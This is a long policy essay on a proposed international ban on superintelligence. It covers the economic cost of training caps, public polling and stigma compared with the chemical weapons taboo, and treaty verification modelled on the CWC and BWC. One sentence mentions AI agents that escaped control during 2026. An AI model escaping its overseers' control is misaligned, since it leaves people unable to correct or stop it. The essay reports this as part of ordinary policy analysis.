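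Anthropic plans to spend far more than its current revenue would cover. It has signed purchase and lease agreements worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, or about $108 billion a year. If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year, Anthropic would take in about $340 billion over the same period, over $100 billion less than these agreements would cost, even before salaries. It may be able to cancel some agreements or let others use the capacity, but its investors are clearly counting on growth. Ehsan (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* that the filing also warns that growth may slow sharply.

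This spending also adds to economic growth, though less than one might expect from the totals. Spending of $108 billion a year is about 0.4% of US output, which is roughly $30 trillion. Such spending raises the growth rate only in years when it increases, and the part that goes to imported chips does not count towards US output.

Most of the expected benefit would come later, if better AI made workers and companies more productive. Finke assumes that governments negotiating a limit would expect unrestricted AI development to bring a substantial, sustained increase in growth. A ban would require them to give up that expected growth, even if current customers kept all their services. This is easier in one respect than giving up existing salaries and profits, because nobody depends on the future growth yet. But companies have already borrowed and built in anticipation of it.

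### The cost of three possible bans

The narrowest ban would forbid larger training runs and leave existing models in use. A wider one would also restrict research into better methods. The widest would shut down most AI chips, including those that run existing models.

The table estimates what each restriction would cost a developer and the US economy over five years. It assumes that the developer starts with Anthropic's present revenue, which would grow by 30% a year without restrictions. Revenue would still grow by 10% a year under a cap on training, because the developer could sell existing models to new customers, and by 5% under research limits. For the economy, the table assumes that AI progress would otherwise add half a percentage point to US growth each year, half of it from larger training runs and half from research. These rates are illustrative, not forecasts.

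| Ban | Developer's present income | Developer's income forgone over five years | Share of expected income kept | US output forgone over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | Kept | $410 billion | 57% | $1.1 trillion |
| Cap on training and limits on research | Kept | $480 billion | 49% | $2.3 trillion |
| Shutdown of most AI chips | Lost | $950 billion | Almost none | $3.1 trillion |

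The output figures add up the losses over five years. If a ban lowers growth by b each year in an economy of size Y, output is lower by about bY in the first year, 2bY in the second and 5bY in the fifth, or 15bY in total. The chip shutdown also removes existing services, valued in the table at $160 billion a year, assuming all other developers together earn about as much as Anthropic. The developer's losses overlap with the economy's, so adding the two columns would count some losses twice. Other countries would also have losses.

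#### A cap on training

Developers and their investors would lose most from a cap on training, followed by the companies that sell them chips and data centres. If Anthropic had meant to use half of its planned capacity for training, its suppliers could lose up to $54 billion a year in orders, unless it used the chips to serve more customers instead. Customers would keep the AI services they already have, and better methods would still improve these somewhat, though more slowly.

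The level of the cap would affect who gains and who loses. A cap at the current frontier would let slower companies catch up, and prices would probably fall. MIRI's proposed cap is lower, so nobody could lawfully train a rival to the strongest existing models. This would protect the owners of those models from new competitors, which might make up for some of their lost growth at their customers' expense.

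#### A cap with research limits

Limits on research would also hurt AI researchers, universities and young companies. Users would lose too, because much of the same research makes models cheaper to run. The researchers' income is a small part of the total loss. If 20,000 people earned an average of $500,000, their combined pay would be $10 billion a year. The much larger loss in the table comes from the assumption that research contributes as much to growth as bigger training runs do. If developers can get most of the remaining gains by using existing models better, the cost would be lower.

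#### A shutdown of most AI chips

The widest ban would take away services that people already pay for and leave owners with data centres they could not use. Chip designers, manufacturers such as TSMC and the lenders who finance data centres would lose heavily. Under contracts such as Anthropic's, either the developer would pay for capacity it couldn't use or its suppliers would lose the sale.

Scher and colleagues considered eliminating existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others far more time to respond. They instead chose a cap with limits on research because it preserves the use of existing AI. They admit that their plan would still impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that it would mean giving up useful capabilities and America's lead.

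#### How far the estimates could be wrong

The estimates of lost output depend mainly on how much growth AI would otherwise bring. If AI progress added only 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, a cap on training would cost the United States about $225 billion over five years, about five times what the country spent on destroying its chemical weapons. If it added two points, the cost would be $4.5 trillion, about a hundred times that spending.

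Advocates of a ban can accept even the high figure if they think the danger is real. A catastrophe that permanently ended US output of $30 trillion a year would cost about $1,000 trillion in present value, discounting future losses at 3% a year. A cap that cost $1.1 trillion would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by just over a tenth of a percentage point. A government that sees no real danger would consider the whole cost wasted. The calculation also assumes that the pause would reduce the danger rather than just postpone it, which depends on what safety researchers achieve in the meantime.

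### Do commercial and military pressures reinforce each other?

Dasdan expects that if either companies or militaries stopped racing to advance AI, the other would continue, because almost every civilian advance in AI also adds to military power. He sees OpenAI as an example of the commercial pressure. It began as a non-profit, then let investors earn limited profits, and later became a type of for-profit company without those limits to raise more money.

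A government that proposed an AI ban would have to overcome opposition from both its armed forces and some of its most valuable companies. The chemical weapons ban faced no strong opposition from either the military or industry.

A cap on training would allow most current uses to continue, which should make ordinary customers and businesses less hostile to it. It would reassure developers less, because they have signed contracts on the assumption that their income will rise. Under a cap, a developer could keep all its current customers and still be unable to pay for the data centres it has ordered.

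A ban that also applied to competitors would remove one of the main reasons companies spend so much. Dasdan himself describes waste in the race, such as laboratories duplicating each other's research and bidding against each other for staff. A common limit would save money for a company that trains larger models mainly to keep rivals from overtaking it. But it would not help a company that expects to win, and it would still deprive everybody of the new products that better models make possible.

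Leaders of some AI developers called in September 2026 for slower development, which suggests that their companies want common limits, although slowing down is a much smaller step than an indefinite halt. The companies might also benefit from rules that kept newcomers out. Critics suspected the chemical industry of similar motives, but its support still helped get the CWC through the Senate.

Dasdan's argument is stronger on how many groups would oppose a ban than on whether a ban could work once governments had agreed to it. Armies and companies depend on the same chips and often the same models, so a single limit on training would restrain both. Governments also have more direct control over companies on their own territory than over a rival's army.

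### Compensation and shared access

Governments can reduce resistance by paying some of the people who would lose from a ban. The Tokugawa rulers of Japan did this by paying gunsmiths whether or not they made guns. Paying 20,000 AI researchers their full salaries to work on other subjects would cost about $10 billion a year under the assumptions above. Many would prefer to keep working on AI safety or permitted specialised systems, which would cost governments less.

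Compensating companies for unused capacity would be far more expensive. If governments paid half of Anthropic's planned computing costs until 2030, they would spend about $54 billion a year on one company. The United States spent an average of about $1.4 billion a year destroying its chemical weapons. Governments could use the capacity themselves, for instance to run existing models for hospitals and schools, or recover part of the money by taxing developers whose older models no longer faced new competitors. They could also refuse to compensate investors who knew that a ban was possible, but those investors would then have more reason to lobby against the ban.

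Payments between rival states also have a precedent. The United States pledged more than $1 billion to help Russia destroy its chemical weapons, according to IDSA (2017), an Indian defence research institute, and Germany, Britain, Canada and Sweden also gave substantial help. The money mattered most in the 1990s, when Russia was poor, and the aid declined as its economy recovered. China would not need such aid today, so the United States would have to offer it something other than money.

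Scher and colleagues suggest offering smaller countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country with no prospect of building a frontier model might gain more from reliable access to an existing one than it would lose by promising not to build its own. Deciding where to put the chips is difficult. Keeping them in the United States and China would leave other countries dependent on the goodwill of those two governments, but if every member hosted some, a government that left the agreement could seize the chips on its territory and start training sooner.

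Finke proposes raising the limit in stages as safety conditions are met. A company that expected to resume larger training runs would have a commercial reason to pay for the research needed to meet those conditions. It would also have a reason to satisfy their wording without making its systems safer, so Finke wants conditions that still measure the real risk when companies are trying hard to meet them.

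## Public support and stigma

Armed forces and companies would lose from an AI ban, so its advocates hope public feeling will outweigh those interests. Approval in a poll is the weakest form of support, because respondents give up nothing by expressing it and politicians can ignore it. A political movement changes how people vote and donate, so a politician who ignores it can lose an election. A stigma makes officials ashamed to break a rule even when breaking it would suit them. Chemical weapons have carried a stigma for decades. In the United States, limits on AI have broad approval and a young movement behind them, but governments still boast of leading in AI.

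### How gas became taboo

In the American Legion's *The World's Red Line*, the political scientist Richard Price explains the argument of his 1997 book *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*. He doubts that people naturally find gas more horrible than other weapons, because First World War soldiers disagreed about it. Wilfred Owen wrote a poem about a man dying of gas, but the soldiers in Erich Maria Remarque's *All Quiet on the Western Front* feared tanks more. The strategist B. H. Liddell Hart survived a gas attack and later recommended gas as more humane than conventional weapons. In 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, called it "one of the most humane weapons of warfare".

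Price gives more weight to the law. Delegates at The Hague banned gas shells in 1899 partly because they wanted their peace conference to produce some agreements, and it was easy to give up a weapon that nobody had. Armies broke the ban on a huge scale in the First World War, but the ban had already set gas apart from other weapons. People condemned other weapons when armies used them in certain ways, such as against civilians or the shipwrecked, but they argued over gas even when it hit only soldiers. After the war, the American general Amos Fries wanted gas to be treated like bombs and shells and forbidden only against cities and noncombatants. Instead, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war altogether.

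The Protocol's preamble appeals to "the general opinion of the civilised world". Such language made restraint a mark of a civilised state, a theme of Price's book. It also left less protection for people whom many Europeans did not regard as civilised. Spain used gas in Morocco, and Italy used it in Ethiopia.

Over the following decades, not using gas became a tradition. Gas had seldom reached civilians in the First World War, so they never got used to it as they did to bombing, and still dreaded it like a new weapon. Hitler did not use gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, largely because he feared retaliation. Price argues that this precedent came to matter more than his reason for setting it. When US senators debated Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, they remarked that even Hitler had not done this. Luck also helped the tradition survive. Price wonders whether the United States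 would have used gas if the fighting on the Pacific islands had lasted another year or two, since President Truman did not seem to share Roosevelt's dislike of it.

Diplomats in 1899 feared gas as a future weapon of the powerful, but a century later it had become a weapon of the weak and a sign of what Price calls "pariah status". Few weapons have acquired such a lasting stigma. Bunk's *The International Chemical Weapons Taboo* points out that people also condemned the crossbow, firearms and drones at first, and in nearly every such case came to accept them. Even for gas, 94 years passed between the Hague declaration and the signing of the CWC.

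### What the taboo did on its own

Price makes a good argument that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why states have refrained from using chemical weapons. In scores of wars, a state that had them did not use them even though its enemy had none. Devereaux would reply that strong armies had better weapons, but soldiers at the time did not always think so. During the Second World War, an American general, Alden Waitt, called gas "the most promising of all weapons" against the caves from which Japanese troops were fighting, in a campaign that killed many Americans. He may have been wrong about how well gas would work, but the United States did not use it despite such advice.

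Governments that broke the taboo met very different responses. The Reagan administration largely played down Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s. Syria's attack in August 2013 brought threats of American military action, although more than 100,000 casualties from other weapons had not. President Barack Obama said that the world had set this red line. Price agrees that the taboo already existed, but he thinks events would have gone very differently if Obama had reacted as Reagan did. A taboo therefore depends on powerful governments that are willing to act on it, and they may not do so when the offender is useful to them.

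Stigma can also drive a forbidden activity into hiding without stopping it. Syria joined the CWC after the 2013 attack, then used sarin again and denied it. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons for two decades. The need for secrecy somewhat limited the use of gas, because a government cannot use a weapon on a large scale and keep it secret for long. It would offer much less protection under an AI ban, since a superintelligence built in secret could be just as dangerous as one built in public.

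The taboo on gas probably mattered most when gas offered only a modest advantage and leaders had to decide whether that advantage was worth the disgrace. Frontier AI offers a larger advantage, so an equally strong stigma would restrain fewer governments.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists widely agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports building it. More than 71,000 people have signed, over twice as many as signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

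The signatories listed by the Future of Life Institute include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement's wording helps explain this range, because it allows both people who never want superintelligence and people who want it as soon as it is safe to sign.

Polls show the same ambiguity. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online just before the statement came out, and the Future of Life Institute published the results. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI, including supporters' and critics' views. In September 2026 the progressive news site Common Dreams reported on a Data for Progress survey about the Sanders-Casar bill. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*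 (2026) covered American adults in the same month. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll of registered voters.

| Position | Poll | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop superhuman AI | Bryson Gillette, 2,000 adults | 30% |
| Never develop it, or only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | Bryson Gillette | 64% |
| Pause immediately "until safety is proven" | Bryson Gillette | Just under two-thirds |
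| Pause advanced AI for now and ban superintelligence permanently | Data for Progress, over 1,300 likely voters, in Common Dreams | 68% |
| Stop developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated" | Quinnipiac University Poll, adults | 30% |
| Slow down | Quinnipiac University Poll | 47% |
| Require independent safety standards, even if this slows development | Quinnipiac University Poll | 86% |
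| Develop AI carefully, rather than rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | Fox News, registered voters, in Balara | 80% |

In a Bryson Gillette poll, almost two-thirds of respondents supported a halt until AI is safe, compared with 30% in a Quinnipiac poll. The main reason for the difference is probably the form of the question. Bryson Gillette asked about each approach separately, so people could support several, and many did. Quinnipiac asked which of four options came closest to the respondent's view. Many people who would accept a halt evidently prefer a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

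The 68% support for the Sanders-Casar bill has a similar weakness. The question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so a respondent who wanted only the pause might still have said yes. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI.

Safety standards are more popular than any kind of halt. In surveys for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters chose mandatory standards whenever they were an option. A politician who wants to please worried voters can therefore offer standards rather than a ban.

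The public puts less weight on competing with China than on keeping AI under control. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But the Fox question in the table offered people a careful approach without mentioning that it might mean falling behind.

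These polls surveyed only Americans, so they don't measure how much support an AI ban would have in Europe or China. Not many Americans expect a ban to work, either. In Bryson Gillette's poll, two-thirds of respondents thought somebody would develop superhuman AI, and only 23% thought something would prevent it.

### From polls to votes

The November 2026 congressional elections tested whether these opinions affect votes. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about AI data centres helped them in key races. Voters also sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

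The industry's spending did not win elections for most of its candidates. Super PACs, committees that can spend without limit on elections, spent $72.3 million on the contest over AI. Gage attributes $27.9 million of this to groups that want light regulation, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Groups that want stricter rules spent the other $44.4 million. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost.

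The number of votes AI changed is less clear. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but Hiscott and Hendrycks note in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (2026) that more people named government corruption, the cost of living or the war with Iran. Most Republican voters did not want a data centre in their area either, but they still voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Some of the Republicans backed by the AI industry would have lost anyway, because it was a good year for Democrats.

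Opposition to data centres is also different from opposition to superintelligence. People may object to a data centre because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills, and most of the proposed bans would allow data centres that only run existing models. A company that cannot build in one state can try another state or country.

The campaigns against data centres and superintelligence can still help each other. William Lawrence won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan partly by appealing to fears about data centres, then called for a pause on both data centres and new AI models. Local campaigns could bring members and money to a movement against superintelligence that would struggle to attract them by warning about a future machine.

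### Lawmakers for and against

Support for a ban in Congress comes mainly from the left. Sanders and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wrote the bill, which would also direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. There are some unusual sympathisers on the right, and Sanders attended a conference on AI with Bannon in September. Cappelletti writes that the issue has scrambled political alliances.

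Many politicians who worry about AI want something milder than a ban. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". The governors of Maryland and California announced their own measures. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

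Casar also reported that people in the industry and elsewhere object to the United States pausing without an international agreement. That objection could help win support for a treaty, but it means a domestic ban would lose some support if China refused to join.

The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bill after the new Congress meets in January 2027, because bills lapse when a Congress ends. Democratic control improves the bill's chances of a hearing, but President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses. More than 70 members of the British Parliament support a ban, but the British government does not.

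### What hinders a stigma on AI

Many people use AI every day, whereas few ever had chemical weapons at home or at work. By March 2026, 51% of Americans had used AI to research something they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier, and the share who had never used it had fallen from 33% to 27% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Using AI may make people more tolerant of it. In the Bryson Gillette survey, daily users were among the groups most likely to support unrestricted development, though only 39% of them did.

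People could stigmatize superintelligence without stigmatizing chatbots, just as they stigmatize poison gas but not the chlorine in swimming pools. Casar makes this distinction when he praises AI's potential for medicine. It would be harder to maintain if superintelligence arrived as the next version of a product people already liked. Price thinks gas stayed frightening because civilians never got used to it, but they could easily get used to AI through a series of slightly better models.

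Gallup (2026) reports that young American adults have become more negative about AI even though they use it. Bryson Gillette tested people's knowledge of what current AI systems can do. Among those who scored highest, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest. But 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development, so knowledge of the technology does not always lead to caution.

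Prestige is a larger obstacle. In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was far ahead. Price contrasts chemical weapons with nuclear weapons, which still give their owners status. AI is more like nuclear weapons in this respect, and officials are unlikely to feel ashamed of a project their president describes as a national triumph.

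AI also lacks a disaster like the gas attacks of 1915. Miotti argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should not wait for "another warning shot". The history of gas partly supports him, because the first ban came before the first large attack, and the war left many soldiers indifferent to gas or even in favour of it. But the first ban failed, and the second came only after the war. An AI disaster might not lead to a ban at all. If an enemy used AI to shut down a country's power grid, that country's government might well conclude that it needed better AI of its own.

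Advocates of a ban can reply that people have a more personal reason to fear superintelligence. Outrage over gas attacks in Syria required people in other countries to care about strangers, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everyone. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned. This fear can motivate people who feel no moral revulsion at the technology.

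The share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in a year, to 55% in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). It was 53% in September, despite a summer of warnings about AI agents that escaped control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI acting on its own. Someone who worries more about human misuse might prefer that a trusted government build superintelligence first.

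A stigma might form sooner among the people who build AI. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", but such resignations are still rare. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but he has stayed. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can do frontier research, so if a large share of them refused to do it, companies would slow down even without a law.

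### Governments that do not answer to voters

American voters can punish a president who breaks an AI ban if they learn of it, but Chinese citizens cannot vote Xi Jinping out. Public opinion may still matter to him, since authoritarian governments also worry about unrest, but campaigners cannot run candidates against his policy or spend money to defeat it. The Chinese state can also keep a forbidden project out of the press, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons program.

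The chemical taboo affected such governments mostly through pressure from other states. Syria and several other Middle Eastern states tried to use chemical weapons as a cheap substitute for the status that nuclear weapons bring. Price writes that the great powers resisted this, and by 2013 only a handful of states remained outside the CWC. Such pressure works best when strong states apply it to weak ones. China would be harder to isolate than Syria, and an American government racing to build superintelligence could not credibly call China a pariah for doing the same.

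Scientists and officials may have more influence in Beijing than the public does. Andrew Yao, who signed the 2025 statement, is one of China's most eminent computer scientists. A leader convinced that he could not control a superintelligence would have his own reasons to stop developing one, whatever his citizens thought. But this persuasion would happen in private, so foreign governments would find it hard to tell whether it had worked.

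Strong public support for a ban could weaken democracies' bargaining position. If American voters forced their government to halt AI development regardless of what China did, China could benefit without promising anything in return. Movements for an AI ban would help a treaty more by demanding a mutual halt, and their supporters would then want proof that the other side had stopped.

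## Checking that states comply

Neither the United States nor China would stop developing advanced AI on the other's word. Each would want verification, a way to check that the other is keeping the agreement. Verification is hard for any treaty because inspectors have to tell forbidden work from permitted work that looks much the same, and because the access they need may expose secrets unrelated to the treaty.

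### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. American analysts could tell the two apart without visiting, and the United States dropped its demand for inspections in the talks that first limited the missiles.

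The Carter administration wanted to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it was harmless. Three rounds of talks had failed by 1989.

Scholars of arms control draw two tests from cases like these: how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how much else inspectors would see while checking it. Nuclear technology does badly on the first test, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. It does well on the second, because nuclear plants stand apart from the rest of the army and the economy, so governments could accept intrusive inspections. AI does badly on both, because a military model and a civilian one can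 look identical, and the same data centre may serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces. Some scholars therefore expect attempts to control military AI to fail.

Their argument has less force against the proposed AI bans, which would apply to military and civilian developers alike. An inspector enforcing a compute threshold would need to know whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one, and for how long, but not what the model was for. That is still hard to establish, but training and running a model make different physical demands on the equipment. Limits on research would bring back the original problem, since a permitted experiment and a forbidden one may differ by a few lines of code.

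Governments could regulate how states use AI instead of how they develop it, because use is easier to observe. But other states would then learn of a violation only after it had caused damage, which advocates of a ban on superintelligence could not accept.

### Inspections that expose secrets

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that two rivals who both arm often end up poorer and no safer than if they had agreed to hold back. Inspections could remove the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for why rivals don't agree. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse inspections because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

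They express this in a model in which one state might arm and the other might monitor it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, an agreement can hold without inspections only if

[p + d(1 − p)]V ≥ pG − c

where:

- p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period
- d is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded
- V is the value the agreement creates, which is the most a cheat can lose
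- G is the gain from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished
- c is the cost of the effort

For example, if p = 0.1, V = 10 and c = 1, a 22% chance of detection is enough to deter a state when G is 40, but the chance has to be 89% when G is 100. When G is 120, even certain detection will not deter the state, because its effort might succeed before anyone can respond. The more decisive a government expects superintelligence to be (the higher G is), the closer to perfect the monitoring has to be.

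Inspections raise the chance of detecting a violation, but they may also weaken the inspected state in a later conflict. If they weaken it too much, the monitoring state will be tempted to exploit what it has learned, so the other state will not let inspectors in. The two cannot make a deal if no level of access reveals enough to the monitoring state while keeping the inspected state safe enough.

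Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, and outsiders took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure that Germany was militarily inferior, while Britain feared that they would reveal its own weaknesses. During the Cold War, most American-Soviet arms agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

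This trade-off would be severe under an AI ban. A register of every large data centre would also give adversaries a list of targets. Inspectors might learn which chips run an army's intelligence systems, or find a way to copy a model. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own proposal. Several methods under development would let inspectors check what a chip is doing without reading its code, and a treaty's prospects depend a good deal on whether these methods work.

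### How the OPCW checks the chemical industry

The CWC manages the trade-off by giving inspectors limited access to many places and wide access to a few. Members first declare any chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and the civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in bulk, the threshold is 30 tonnes a year. Members also declare large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

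OPCW inspectors then visit a selection of the declared plants. They compare the declaration with the plant's records and equipment, may take samples, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals such as sarin. The treaty's annex sets separate rules for each schedule and for other chemical plants. A plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals, which are more dangerous than those in Schedule 3, gets 48 hours' notice, and the inspectors may stay for up to four days.

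Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, routine inspections cover only sites that a government has declared. If a member suspects a secret site, it can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to call the request frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. But the accused state can delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country.

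No member has requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the CWC took effect. An accuser risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and may have to reveal how it got its evidence. Coe and Vaynman mention research finding that a state that discloses evidence of cheating may lose the ability to detect the next case. The power to request an inspection may still discourage some cheats, but nobody knows how well it would work against a determined government.

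The 108-hour delay would matter more for AI than for chemicals. Nerve agents leave residues that are difficult to remove in that time, but a developer can delete the records of a training run in minutes and take the trained model elsewhere. Ten thousand H100 chips could also finish a training run of almost 2 × 10²⁴ operations during the delay, about twice the upper limit in MIRI's draft.

The OPCW (2025) adopted a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, of which €33.2 million is for verification, and provisionally €82.0 million for 2027. It has about 500 staff. The budget pays for 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, which was the usual annual number before the pandemic. India argued in *Administrative and Financial Matters*, a statement to the other members, that the OPCW could have afforded 241 in 2026 as well. In 1997, American officials expected so many sites in the United States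 to file declarations that visiting that many would take more than eight years, even at 241 inspections a year. Most plants are therefore likely to go years between inspections. This has been acceptable for chemical weapons, partly because a few tonnes of hidden nerve agent would not change the balance between great powers.

Even the modest system for checking compliance with the chemical weapons ban is short of money. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that a quarter of the year's budget was missing in November, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December, and work on destroying weapons in Syria might stop too. The shortfall is more than twice the €8 million to €9 million that the OPCW tries to keep in reserve.

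The dispute goes beyond late payment. Koblentz (2026) writes in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Stricker (2026) notes in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department itself had said the two affected agencies advance American security.

An AI inspectorate could be adequately funded. One with ten times the OPCW's budget would cost about $900 million a year, or 1% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue, and a levy on chips could pay for it. But if the inspectorate depended on yearly payments from the United States and China, either country could easily weaken it by withholding them.

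### The BWC's missing inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of about four people in Geneva. They organise meetings and collect member states' yearly reports, but they have no authority to check whether the reports are true, and many states send none.

During the BWC negotiations, Britain, which had proposed the treaty, thought verification was technically impossible. The Nixon administration had already given up its own biological weapons and saw little need for inspections. Revelations about the Soviet programme later changed many governments' minds about verification. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations.

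The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the inspections would put business secrets at risk and would not catch cheats. The second argument had some merit. Weapons work looks much like vaccine work, and a programme can destroy most of its germs and start again from a small stock, so an inspector who arrives a week late may find nothing. Supporters of the protocol thought that declarations and visits would still make a secret programme riskier and more expensive to run. The talks collapsed that year, and members have not negotiated an inspection system since.

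A working group has been discussing how to strengthen the BWC since 2023, and its mandate includes verification. During the group's eighth session in 2026, CBW Events, which reports on such meetings, wrote that delegates had provisionally accepted about 70% of the chairman's draft. Governments can still withdraw that acceptance. CBW Events saw substantial challenges in the rest, and delegates were still revising four connected paragraphs. The BWC opened for signature more than half a century ago, and even full agreement on the text would be only a step towards inspections.

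### How often states accept inspections

Treaties without inspections are common. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, used an Uppsala University database to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by type of oversight. Nearly 40% had none. The others at least allowed members to raise concerns with each other, required them to report on their own compliance, or required them to accept checks by an independent body.

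Governments reached 17 agreements with independent checks in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable, and that this time has passed.

These numbers are less discouraging than they look. The count gives a minor border agreement the same weight as a major treaty, and some agreements need no inspectors because outsiders can see enough to check compliance. Wan and colleagues list the Cold War SALT agreements on missiles among the achievements of independent inspection, but Lamberth and Scharre note that the two superpowers checked those agreements with their own intelligence. Under an AI ban, states could use satellites and spies to check the largest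 data centres, but not small ones.

Rivals may also not need to trust each other to reach an agreement. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements possible. Rivals who had expected each other to cheat then take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive checks. If she is right, a change of leadership in Washington or Beijing could create an opportunity for an AI ban, even while the two governments still distrusted each other.

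### What outsiders can see of AI development

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to track. A handful of companies make the most advanced ones, so inspectors at their factories could count each chip as it left. The largest data centres need big buildings, cooling equipment and new power lines, which satellites can photograph during construction.

Smaller sites are much harder to find. A thousand H100s use about as much power as a thousand homes, no more than a large hospital or modest factory might use, so their electricity use would not arouse suspicion. Several such sites could also share a training run, although slow links between them would make it less efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves rather than relying on finding secret data centres, because the chips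 pass through a narrow supply chain before anyone can hide them.

Chips bought before a treaty are a bigger problem. If the world had ten million H100-class chips and inspectors accounted for 99.9% of them, the missing 10,000 could perform 10²⁴ operations in about two days. Scher and colleagues propose searching for these older chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, power data, intelligence and challenge inspections. A cooperative government could find most of the chips on its territory, but one that wanted to hide a few thousand would control many of the records.

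Algorithms leave almost nothing to inspect. A researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard, test it on a few chips and email it abroad. Finished models are nearly as hard to track. A model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) takes up about one terabyte at two bytes each, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Inspectors could count the servers in a building correctly and still not know how many copies of a model had left it.

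### Which sites inspectors would have to find

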